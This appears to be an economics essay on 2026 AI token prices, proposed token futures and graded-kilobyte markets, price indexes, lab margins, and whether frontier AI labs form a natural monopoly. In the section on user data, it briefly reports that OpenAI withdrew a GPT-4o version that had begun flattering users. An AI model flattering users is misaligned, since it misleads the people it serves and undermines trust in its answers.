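*AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) proposes a Standard Inference Token, which can come from any model that matches GPT-4 Turbo's January 2024 scores on three public tests of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics. Each futures contract covers a million of these tokens. When it expires, the buyer and seller settle in cash against an index of token prices, and no tokens are delivered. The index weights each provider by its volume, up to a limit of 30%, and divides each price by the model's test score relative to the standard.

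Nearly every model now on sale would meet a standard from 2024, so the index would mix very cheap models with very expensive ones, and the adjustment is much too weak to make them comparable. Suppose the standard score is 86. A model that scores 95 and costs $25 enters the index at $22.63, and one that scores 88 and costs $1.15 enters at $1.12. If each model's providers have half the volume, the index is $11.88. If customers move until the cheaper model's providers have three-quarters of the volume, the index falls 45% to $6.50, although no seller has changed its price.

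The definition also leaves out speed and the mix of input and output tokens. Galaxy objects that it grades the model but not the host, even though hosts running identical parameters score between 76% and 100% on a test of tool use. The contract is also tiny, though that would be easy to change. At $2 per million tokens it would be worth $2, while an oil contract at $60 a barrel is worth $60,000.

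Xing estimates from 10,000 simulated price paths that futures would cut the volatility of a buyer's costs by 62% to 78%. The benefit depends on how closely the buyer's price follows the futures price. By Xing's formula, hedging removes a share of the variance equal to the square of the correlation between the two prices. A correlation of 0.85 removes 72% of the variance, which reduces the typical swing in costs by 47%. The correlation might be much lower for a company that uses only Claude.

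*The Graded Kilobyte* (Sarantinos, 2026) proposes charging for each kilobyte of output after compression with zstd, a free program. It rejects the token as a unit because labs divide text into tokens in different ways. Buyers would pay nothing separately for input or for the model's reasoning. Anyone could check the bill by running zstd, and repetitive padding would add little to the bill because it compresses well.

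An independent grader would rate quality. The best public model would always be Grade-100, and the others would get lower grades, such as Grade-97 or Grade-85, which the grader would revise as models improved. It would generate new test questions each time, so that labs couldn't train on them, and slip test requests into about 0.05% of customers' ordinary traffic to catch hosts that lowered quality. The grader would start by buying tokens from hosts and reselling graded kilobytes at a markup. Auctions every five minutes would follow, then trading by speculators and finally an exchange.

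This design handles quality much better than Xing's, because the grade moves with the best models and covers the host as well. But free input is a serious weakness. In the example of the agent, a host that charges $1.40, $0.26 and $4.40 would bill 4.6 cents, 81% of it for input. A seller who couldn't charge for input would have to raise the price of output for everyone, and customers with short requests and long answers would go back to buying ordinary tokens, leaving the seller with only the costly customers. Sarantinos sees this danger and would adjust the price every few minutes, but customers with short requests would overpay at any average price. He also expects caching to make input much cheaper, which would help more. His firm, Veltisto, is building a commercial version, and the grader would profit from the traffic it grades, so the scheme relies on rival graders to keep the grades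 honest.

### Trading so far

There was no sign of substantial token trading by the end of 2026. The Grid was inviting customers to test its exchange, and Xing did not expect the right conditions for a futures launch before 2027. A company can already buy requests from a cheap host and resell them as they arrive, which is how Sarantinos' grader would start. Galaxy therefore goes too far in claiming that tokens cannot be traded at all for now. It reasons that hosts produce tokens on demand and buyers use them up on delivery, so nobody can buy them where they are cheap and sell them where they are expensive. Electricity is also hard to store, and it has had futures markets since the 1990s.

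Galaxy expects traders to use chip rents instead, and compares a host to an oil refinery, which earns the difference between the prices of crude and petrol. The rent of an H100 rose from $1.63 an hour in February 2026 to $3.28 in May. If a host had bought May futures in February at a hypothetical $2.05, it would have paid $3.28 for the chip in May and gained $1.23 on the futures, for a net cost of $2.05. If the rent had stayed at $1.63, it would have lost $0.42 on the futures and again paid $2.05 in all. The futures would not have protected the host against a fall in token prices, and they would have been a poor hedge if most of its chips were newer than the H100.

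A market for chip time has begun to form. Ornn publishes an index of chip rents and Architect runs an exchange, but Galaxy, an investor in both, gives no trading volumes. CME's larger contract was still waiting for the regulator's approval. Oil traders exchange a million or more contracts a day in each of Brent and WTI, so the daily trade in either is roughly ten times the amount of oil the world burns in a day.

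## Token prices and profit margins in 2026

Labs with closed models also cut prices in 2026. In late July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by more than 80%. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) took this as evidence that models had become a commodity in *A Change in AI Strategy*. The cut came within three days of the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, according to 许's *AI交易裂缝扩大*. By mid-August, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

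Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and expense software, publishes the most widely quoted measure of the fall in token prices. Its customers paid an average of $10 per million tokens in early 2024 and $2.50 in March 2025, according to *The cost of AI is decreasing* (2025). The average then fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September, a drop of 41%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

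### How the indexes are built

Ramp calculates an average price per token by dividing what businesses paid OpenAI and Anthropic by the number of tokens they used. This price reflects discounts, the actual mix of input and output, and the low price of cached input. But Ramp's customers are disproportionately start-ups and technology firms, and its data exclude direct contracts and sales through cloud marketplaces, which bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

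Silicon Data's LLM Token Expenditure Index is a daily average price across more than 400 models. Salas, in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, calls it an expenditure-weighted average, while Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, calls it a volume-weighted one. The two can differ greatly. If customers buy 9 million tokens at $1 per million and 1 million at $10 per million, the volume-weighted price is $1.90 per million. The expenditure-weighted price is $5.74, because the expensive model accounts for more than half of the spending.

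The index's name has also caused confusion. In June, Fortune (2026) cited it as evidence that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, but the index measures the average price customers pay per token. If it doubled, that was probably because customers had moved to more expensive models.

The Grid, which hopes to run an exchange for inference, values the tokens that pass through OpenRouter at list prices, assuming three input tokens for each output token. *Grid Intelligence Indices* (2026) put the price at $4.36 per million tokens on 2 September, down 32% in a week. It also gave the day's totals as $19.4 million and 17.43 trillion tokens, an average of $1.11 per million. The index is nearly four times higher because it gives more weight to the models with the most spending. Spending and volume both rose 28.2% that week, so the plain average did not change, and the 32% fall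 came entirely from a change in which models had the most weight.

Ornn, which also tracks chip rents, publishes separate indexes of what customers pay Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Index | Earlier price per million | Later price per million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, as of September | $1.15 (March) | $0.68 (early September) | −41% |
| Ramp, in Phillips | $1.22 (late February) | $0.63 (October) | −48% |
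| Silicon Data, in Phillips | $2.07 (late May) | $0.95 (October) | −54% |
| Ornn's Anthropic index, in 许 | over $1.70 (mid-September) | $0.83 | about −51% |
| The Grid | $6.37 (26 August) | $4.36 (2 September) | −32% |

All the price estimates fell, but their levels differ, even for a single company. Ramp put Anthropic's average price at 90 cents in early September, and Ornn put it at almost twice that about a week later.

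The average price of tokens can fall even if no seller cuts its prices. Suppose a lab charges $2 per million new input tokens and 20 cents per million cached ones. A customer with half of its input cached pays an average of $1.10 per million. If agents running long tasks raise the cached share to 80%, the average falls to 56 cents. Chris Clark of OpenRouter told Phillips that this shift was one reason for the decline.

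Customers also moved to cheaper models, but price cuts and caching probably did more to lower average prices. The share of tokens that Ramp's customers bought from frontier models fell from 53% in August to 45% in early September, after some companies made cheaper models the default for their staff. At the effective rates Ramp published for April, this shift would lower the average price by roughly 4% if customers used only Claude Opus 4.6 ($1.00) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($0.62), and by roughly 14% if they used only GPT-5.5 ($1.42) and GPT-5-nano ($0.07). From 1 August to early September, the average price fell 38% at OpenAI and 22% at Anthropic, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*.

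Another reason, according to Steve Hou of Silicon Data, was that companies were sending work to open models instead. That can't explain Ramp's index, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used platforms that serve open models.

### Prices for the same quality

Suppose a lab sells a model for $10, and six months later it releases one twice as capable at the same price, without changing the price of the first. An index that tracks each model's price shows no change, but customers now pay half as much for the same capability.

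*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models. Zhu gave each model a single capability score, estimated from its results on many public benchmarks, and used a regression to estimate how the price of a given level of capability changed from month to month. From January 2025 to July 2026, the prices of models already on sale fell 7% a year, while the price of a given level of capability fell about 40% a year, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the estimate dropped to 29% a year and its range included no fall at all.

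All of the decline in Zhu's index came in 2025, mostly in months when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. This conflicts less with Ramp's 41% than it seems to, because Zhu uses list prices, which leave out discounts and caching, and the data end just as OpenAI's largest cuts began. Roytburg's figures imply that Ramp's customers were still paying OpenAI about 77 cents and Anthropic about $1.15 on 1 August.

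*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a faster fall of 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026. Its index gives more weight to the models that customers use most, whereas Zhu's main index weights all listings about equally. Weighting by use also made the decline steeper in Zhu's check on 56 models. Zhu's data were too thin to establish whether the price of a completed task fell. Zhu applied a single count of tokens per task, from July or August 2026, to every earlier month, and the data cover only 14 of the 87 models that another study found cheapest for their level of performance.

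The March 2026 paper *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* instead asks whether cheap and expensive models behave alike. Its title refers to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 prices for well-known models released since 2020 and sorted models into three tiers by the price of their input. For each tier Du fitted the curve

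> P(t) = P₀ · e^(−λt)

where *t* is the number of years since the tier's first price and λ is the rate of decline. The time the price takes to halve is ln 2 / λ.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Time to halve | Fall per year | Variation in price that time explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50–$5 | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

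Time explains almost none of the variation in flagship prices, so the 3.59-year figure means very little. Du attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They cost an average of 31.5 times as much as other models over four quarters, but the ratio fell from 83 in the third quarter of 2024 to 0.5 in early 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du concludes that the premium came from market power, because DeepSeek could hardly have charged so little if reasoning were inherently expensive.

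Du defines the tiers by price, which is a weakness because a model that becomes much cheaper can drop into another tier, hiding part of the fall. The tiers also don't match the fitted curves. The mid-tier curve starts at $60.73, twelve times the tier's $5 ceiling, and takes five and a half years to fall to $5. Du's example of a mid-tier decline begins with GPT-4 at $30, though the paper elsewhere puts GPT-4 in the flagship tier. The finding that top prices haven't fallen steadily is still believable, since Zhu also found that new models tend to enter at prices close to those of the models they surpass.

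### Price, volume and spending

Cheaper tokens can lead customers to spend more in total. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, an effect now called the Jevons paradox. Whether total spending rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which volume grows when the price falls by 1%. If a town halves its bus fare and twice as many people ride, the elasticity is 1 and revenue stays the same. If three times as many ride, revenue rises by half.

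Spending equals volume times average price, so any two of these figures give the third. The table checks three published sets.

| Data | Volume | Spending | Price change this implies | Price change published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, in Tunguz (2026), *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* | × 11.1 | × 4.7 | −58% | −43% |
| Ramp since January 2025, in the same essay | × 84.8 | × 28.8 | −66% | −54% |
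| November, in EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) | +79% | +8% | −40% | −39% |

Only the EconoTimes figures agree. In the first row, the price probably fell to 43% of its old level, not by 43%, since 4.7 divided by 11.1 is 0.42. Tunguz's estimate that a 1% price cut brings 4.3% more tokens is based on a 43% fall. With a 58% fall, the elasticity is 2.8. His figure for OpenRouter, 6.8, has the same problem and should be about 4.5. I would not trust even the corrected numbers as a forecast, because they are calculated as if all of the growth in usage were a response to price. Many customers used more tokens because the models had improved or they had started using coding agents.

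Tunguz's October essay has a simpler fault. It pairs a 50% rise in token use since July with a 41% fall in price since March. Together, these would mean that spending dropped 12%, but spending since July was about flat. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that August and September were the first months in which token use rose while spending on tokens did not.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending then recovered, rising 1.65% to a new peak in October, while the average price fell another 21%. Ramp's customers must therefore have used over a quarter more tokens for almost the same money. EconoTimes reported that spending grew 40% in October, so the two datasets cover very different customers.

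Ramp also revises its figures substantially. It first put July's median AI spending among the top 1% of firms at $7,400 per employee, then raised that to $7,976 and later to $9,873. It raised August's figure from $7,205 to about $8,570. The revisions were larger than the 10% drop from July to August that caused alarm in September, although the revised data still show a 13% drop. By October the median was $10,200.

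These firms matter because 1% of businesses bring in 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies on Ramp. The median firm spent about $16 per employee in September and the top 1% spent some 600 times as much, so new customers can't make up for a pause among the heaviest users. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) describes those users as companies with agents running around the clock. Stevens (2026) found little support for that in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, because businesses' token use is steady through the working week and drops sharply at weekends, as their other card spending does.

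Lower prices may be opening up other uses. Customer support's share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Engineering still accounted for 72%.

### Margins

Falling prices reduce a seller's gross margin only if its costs fall by a smaller percentage. Suppose a lab sold a million tokens for $1.15 in March at a cost of 60 cents, a gross margin of 48%. If the price drops to 68 cents while better software and smaller models cut the cost to 34 cents, the margin is 50%. The lab now earns 34 cents on each million tokens instead of 55, so it has to sell 62% more tokens to make the same gross profit. Caching also lowers both price and cost, because a lab does much less computation on input it has already processed.

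Chip rents rose 48% over the year to November, according to Tunguz. A company that paid 48% more for an hour of computing and charged 41% less per token would have to produce 2.5 times as many tokens per hour to keep its margin. Labs with long contracts are partly protected from rising rents.

Evans cites widespread reports that inference earns gross margins of 40% to 50%. Those figures count server depreciation as a cost, which depends on a guess about how long the servers last. For example, a lab with $10 of revenue, $4 of depreciation based on a five-year server life, and $1.50 of other running costs has a gross margin of 45%. Depreciating the same servers over seven years would raise the margin to 56%. Gross margin also excludes the cost of training.

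Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which it published in October 2026 and amended on 2 November, gives a fuller picture. These are the quarterly figures from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*:

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
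| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit | $974 million | −$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

An operating margin is lower than a gross margin because it also subtracts the costs of training, research and staff. The adjusted operating margin excludes share-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations. The donation charges came to $2 billion in the third quarter, more than three times the operating loss.

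Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year deals. It spent about $5 billion on this computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Lower-priced new model versions and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That is 3.4% of what Anthropic would otherwise have earned from the same usage, far less than the 22% fall in Ramp's average price. Most of the cuts applied for only part of the quarter, and the $600 million would not include what customers saved by switching to a cheaper model or caching more input.

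With that $600 million and the same costs, Anthropic's adjusted margin would have been about 18%. Price cuts can therefore account for roughly three of the four percentage points it lost. Since expensive computing also lowered the margin, some of Anthropic's other costs must have grown more slowly than its revenue.

The price cuts explain less than half of the slowdown in sales. Anthropic added $5.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second, and the cuts account for $600 million of the difference. SaaStr notes that Claude Opus 5.5 completed a task for about 40% less than Opus 5, and heavy users did not add enough work to offset the reduction. A year earlier, sales growth had jumped from 48% to 132% a quarter after Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the cost of a task. Tunguz treats that as evidence of a price elasticity of demand well above 1, but Opus 4.5 was also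 a better model, and the weaker response to Opus 5.5 shows that a single launch is an unreliable guide.

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, compared with 85 cents at Anthropic, though the two companies may adjust their figures differently. OpenAI's loss includes the cost of building future models, so it doesn't show that the company sells tokens below cost.

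It is also unclear whether the price cuts paid off. Tunguz credited them with lifting OpenAI's annualised revenue to about $70 billion, almost level with Anthropic's. Axios reported in October that the true figure was $20 billion lower, because the earlier one had counted sales through partners in full.

### One market or two

In a commodity market, a seller that charges much more than its rivals loses its customers. Anthropic charged nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI for most of 2026, yet it received 60.5% of token spending by businesses on Ramp in the week to 23 October. In October, 44.8% of those businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI.

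Customers do switch providers, however. Kharazian told Phillips that when a new model comes out, billions of dollars of business spending can shift between providers in a month. In October the share of businesses paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%. Du estimates that OpenAI's share of the market fell from 65% to 34% in the three years to early 2026.

In June the trading firm Citadel Securities suggested another reading, a split between frontier AI, which a few technology-heavy firms can afford, and the everyday AI that the rest of the economy uses. The price gap between open and closed models supports this, and there is a similar gap among the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. In September, frontier models supplied about 45% of the tokens used by Ramp's customers but took 67.7% of token spending, so a frontier token cost about 2.6 times as much as other tokens on average.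 Frontier models' share of spending rose to 69.5% in October.

According to 许, Goldman Sachs found that demand for frontier models had grown half as fast as total demand since December 2025. This is consistent with a split market in which most of the growth is in the lower-priced segment.

But customers will pay only so much for the best models. Fable 5, the best model on sale in July, made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on them, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens but 23% of its token revenue, so customers paid slightly less per token for Sol than OpenAI's average. Caching probably explains much of that, since agents reuse so much of their input.

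The evidence fits a split market better than a single commodity, but the dividing line keeps moving. Companies now use mid-priced models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet for work that they recently gave to the most expensive ones. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* concludes that a model version loses its earning power within months because buyers move to better substitutes, even though its price hardly changes. A lab therefore has to keep replacing its best model to keep charging frontier prices.

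## How many companies can afford to train the leading models

Replacing the best model means paying for another training run, and each run has cost more than the last. Korinek and Vipra cite Epoch AI's estimate that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and a finding that spending on the largest runs had grown about 3.1-fold a year. At that rate, a leading model would cost nearly $4 billion in 2026. If the cost keeps rising faster than the market grows, eventually only one company may be able to pay it.

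### The natural-monopoly argument

Before ChatGPT existed, the legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some machine-learning products may be natural monopolies, especially where development is very expensive and network effects are strong. A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful as more people use it, as a telephone does.

A market is a natural monopoly if splitting production between firms raises the total cost, so that *C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂), where *C*(*Q*) is the cost of making *Q* units. Suppose that training costs $1 billion and serving costs $2 per million tokens. One lab would spend $3 billion to supply a thousand trillion tokens, while two labs sharing the sales would spend $4 billion. At ten times the volume, one lab would spend $21 billion and two would spend $22 billion. One lab is cheaper in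 both cases, but the second lab adds a third to the cost in the small market and only about 5% in the large one.

Korinek and Vipra argue that rising training costs are quickly shrinking the number of labs that a market of a given size can support. They think this helps explain why several start-ups gave up in 2024. Inflection AI, for example, lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft, which paid the company $650 million for a licence. But the market is also growing, and they found it unclear whether training costs or expected profits would grow faster.

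### What followers pay

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reject the argument that high fixed costs make AI a natural monopoly. They point out that a factory can reach full capacity, and a rival may then build the next one as cheaply as the incumbent could. This also applies to data centres but not to models, because a lab whose data centres are full can copy its model to new ones without training it again.

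Their stronger argument is that the fixed cost of training is too small, relative to the market, to keep competitors out. GPT-4 cost OpenAI about $100 million to train, and outsiders have guessed that GPT-5 cost closer to $1 billion. OpenAI spent perhaps $5 billion on serving its users and expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that a lab can match a leading model about six months later for a fraction of the price. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. Capability also rises slowly with computing power, so a lab that spends far less can get a model that is nearly as good. Their main example is DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained in 2024 for just over $5 million. It was far better than GPT-4 and only slightly behind OpenAI's best model. Critics objected that the $5 million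 excludes the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's published figure also excludes research, and that others can now use DeepSeek's methods.

If the cost of matching a model halves every eight months, it falls by only about 40% in six months, so this decline alone doesn't make it cheap to stay six months behind the leaders. A tenfold fall takes more than two years, and by then the leaders have better models. This table assumes that a leading model costs $1 billion today, that the cost of a new leading model triples every year, and that the cost of matching an existing one halves every eight months.

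| Years from now | New leading model | Matching today's model | Matching the previous year's leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | |
| 1 | $3 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion |
| 2 | $9 billion | $0.13 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 3 | $27 billion | $0.04 billion | $3.2 billion |

Any fixed level of ability soon becomes cheap to reach, but the cost of staying close behind the leader triples every year, as the leader's own cost does. A lab that stays one year behind pays about an eighth of what the leader pays, and one that stays six months behind pays about a third.

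Followers can cut costs faster than the halving rule predicts, because they read the leaders' research and can train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. The halving rule would have cut GPT-4's cost to about $16 million by then, and DeepSeek spent a third of that on its final training run.

Goldstein and Salib correctly conclude that a leading lab can charge monopoly prices only for work that no open model can yet do. But that work brings in most of the money. Open models accounted for only 4% of companies' spending in the Menlo Ventures survey.

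### User data

Narechania's argument also relies on user data. A popular product collects more conversations, its owner trains on them, and the better product attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib think this matters little now. Labs once improved their models mainly by training them on more human text. Since late 2024 they have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The scarce input is good problems with answers that a computer can check, which engineers build.

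Training on users' reactions can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had started flattering users. Korinek and Vipra agree that user data isn't the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data can favour the lagging firm if each extra batch is worth much less than the one before.

Coding agents may be an exception. A programming session often ends with code that passes or fails its tests, which is the kind of checkable result reinforcement learning needs. A lab with many users could collect many such results. But Dario Amodei told Patel that the early feedback on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came from Anthropic's own developers, and developers at any large software company could provide similar feedback.

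### Is training small beside the market?

The market has grown about as fast as the cost of a training run. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that customers spent $3 billion on generative AI in 2023. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion, according to *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026). That is 33 times as much, and the cost of a run would rise 30-fold over three years if it grew 3.1-fold a year. On these rough figures, one leading training run cost about 4% of the market's revenue in both 2023 and 2026.

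A single training run is a small part of the cost of staying at the frontier, though. Estimates like the one for Gemini Ultra usually exclude the experiments before the final run. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue. That total covers more than training, but in Amodei's simplified account of the industry, labs use about half of their computing for research. If Anthropic did so, research computing took about 27% of its revenue, before the researchers' pay.

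Goldstein and Salib attribute the labs' losses to investment in research and growth, and say the losses don't show that earlier models failed to pay for themselves. That is probably true, but the labs have to keep making that investment to stay in business.

A newcomer also has to order computing long before it knows how much it will sell. Amodei said that it takes a year or two to build and reserve data centres. He said that if he ordered $1 trillion of computing a year and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments vary, probably because they count different contracts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $441 billion, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a maximum of $567 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives roughly $800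 billion. Even the lowest figure is more than six years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it has used little of its investors' money to get this far. A new lab would therefore need less cash than the commitments suggest, but it would have to persuade suppliers to reserve hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing for a company with no customers.

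### An entry example

Standard economic theory can estimate how many labs a market has room for. Let the price be *P* = *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total amount of inference sold. Each lab pays *c* to serve one unit and a fixed cost *F* to train its model. If *n* identical labs compete on quantity, as in Cournot's model, each earns this much before paying for training:

> (*a* − *c*)² ÷ (*b*(*n* + 1)²)

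Labs keep entering as long as this covers *F*, so the largest number that can survive is the whole number at or just below

> (*a* − *c*) ÷ √(*bF*) − 1

Here are the results for *a* = $110, *c* = $10 and *b* = 1:

| Training cost | Labs | Price per unit | Each lab's earnings before training | Profit after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 9 | $20 | $100 | $0 |
| $400 | 4 | $30 | $400 | $0 |
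| $1,600 | 1 | $60 | $2,500 | $900 |

When training costs $1,600, a single lab can make a comfortable profit without attracting a competitor, because if a second lab entered, each would earn only $1,111, too little to pay for training. Amodei expects entry to stop early for this reason.

With four labs, each has revenue of $600 and spends $200 on serving, a gross margin of 67%. Each also spends $400 on training, so it makes no profit. A high gross margin on inference is therefore consistent with strong competition, because some of that margin has to pay for the next model.

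The number of labs depends as much on the market's growth as on the training cost. Doubling the number of customers halves *b*, so the number of labs plus one is proportional to the square root of the ratio of market size to training cost. If the training cost triples every year while the market only doubles, four labs fall to three after one year, two after two years and one after three. If both triple, all four survive, which is roughly what the figures since 2023 imply.

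The formula takes the training cost as given, but labs choose how much to spend. The economist John Sutton argued in 1991 that in industries where firms compete through research or advertising, a larger market may lead to larger budgets instead of more firms. AI labs seem to behave this way. As revenue grew, they spent it on bigger training runs, so growing demand may never make room for a tenth lab at the frontier.

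### When identical models leave one seller

The result changes if the labs sell identical models and compete on price, as Bertrand's water sellers did. With two labs, the price would fall to $10, leaving nothing to cover training. A company that foresaw this would not train a second model, however low the training cost. If training costs $400, competition on quantity supports four labs and a price of $30, whereas the prospect of a price war leaves one lab charging $60. Interchangeable models can therefore lead to fewer labs and higher prices.

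The threat of entry might still keep the price down. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations* explains that in the late 1970s and early 1980s the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued that fixed costs matter less if a firm can recover them when it leaves. An airline can enter a profitable route, undercut the incumbent and later fly its planes elsewhere. A lab could resell its chips, but not the computing time it had used for training, and its model would lose most of its value within months. Only the hosts of open-weight models can enter and leave so easily, because they never paid for training. They would limit what even a lone frontier lab could charge.

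Limited capacity also prevents a price war. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that if two firms first decide how much capacity to build and then compete on price, they can end up with the same price as if they had competed on quantity. Suppose the $10 cost per unit is entirely for chips, which two labs must order in advance, and each orders enough to serve 33⅓ units. Customers will buy the combined 66⅔ units at about $43. Neither lab gains by charging less, because its chips are already fully used and it couldn't serve more customers. Neither gains by charging more, because it would lose too many sales. Each lab therefore earns $1,111 after paying for chips, which easily covers a $400 training cost.

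This supports Amodei's use of Cournot's model while chips are scarce. The model would stop applying if both labs ordered so many chips that either could serve the whole market, because the chips would then be a past expense and the price could drop to the cost of running them. The labs' capacity is also less fixed than the model assumes, since Anthropic bought extra computing at short notice in the third quarter, at a high price.

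### Amodei's three or four

Amodei's forecast of "three, maybe four" companies is close to the current number. Goldstein and Salib count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and possibly xAI at the frontier. The same four companies led the ranking that Korinek and Vipra took from a public leaderboard in November 2024. When Korinek and Vipra wrote their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model.

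The number of leading labs rose from one to about four, then stayed there while training became several times more expensive. Many more labs are below the top, and sixteen had passed the original GPT-4 by November 2024. The fourth place isn't secure, since Xiaomi's open model has outscored one of xAI's.

There is some historical evidence that newcomers can succeed. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had more money and computers than anyone, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding in March 2023. But a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars when xAI entered, so its success is weaker evidence that newcomers could succeed at today's costs.

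Amodei expects the labs to earn reasonable profits partly because their models differ. He called cloud computing "very undifferentiated" but pointed out that three or four companies still make money from it. Goldstein and Salib also think customers' tastes will keep several labs in business, since some people dislike ChatGPT's manner and others want Claude for code and ChatGPT for mathematics. These differences reduce the risk of a price war and so leave room for more labs than in the pure Bertrand case. The expense and effort of switching supplier would have a similar effect.

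A more serious threat to the number of labs is that AI can help to build AI. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which the lab with the best internal model develops the next one faster and pulls further ahead, in the extreme case to a monopoly. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, closing this loop is the core of the company's business plan, and it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Goldstein and Salib don't address this possibility, which could undo their argument because a follower's savings depend on the leader's methods becoming available.

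Patel put the opposite case to Amodei, that few technologies spread as quickly as improvements in AI algorithms. The evidence so far supports Patel. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model within a few years, and no lab has kept the lead for long since GPT-4.

### Four firms with $10 trillion each

Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies become enormous and earn very little. World output grows by 10% a year for 20 years and reaches $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy, and each takes in $10 trillion a year, some 15 times what Walmart or Amazon earns now. Competition holds their profit margins to about 1%, like those of American grocers, so each makes $100 billion. Most of the benefit goes to everyone else, and inequality of wealth may fall. (Growth of 10% from the $110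 trillion they start with would actually give $740 trillion. Their total fits a start of $100 trillion, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

The scenario is plausible as a forecast of profits but not of prices. In it, companies could charge little more than the energy and computing cost of running their models. But a grocer's 1% profit margin is what remains after rent, wages and every other cost, and grocers mark up their goods by much more than that. AI companies would also need a larger markup to pay for training. If each company spent $1 trillion of its $10 trillion revenue on training and kept $100 billion as profit, serving customers would cost $8.9 trillion, and its prices would have to be about 12% above the cost of serving them.

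If prices fell to the cost of serving, some of the four labs would have to drop out or stop competing at the frontier. The scenario therefore requires competition strong enough to remove excess profit but weak enough to let the labs cover their training costs. This can happen if the four labs compete on quantity or if their models differ somewhat.

Thin margins at the labs also wouldn't guarantee that the public would get the gains. Goldstein and Salib admit that a dominant supplier elsewhere in the supply chain, such as a chipmaker, could take them instead.

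### Regulating like a utility, or waiting

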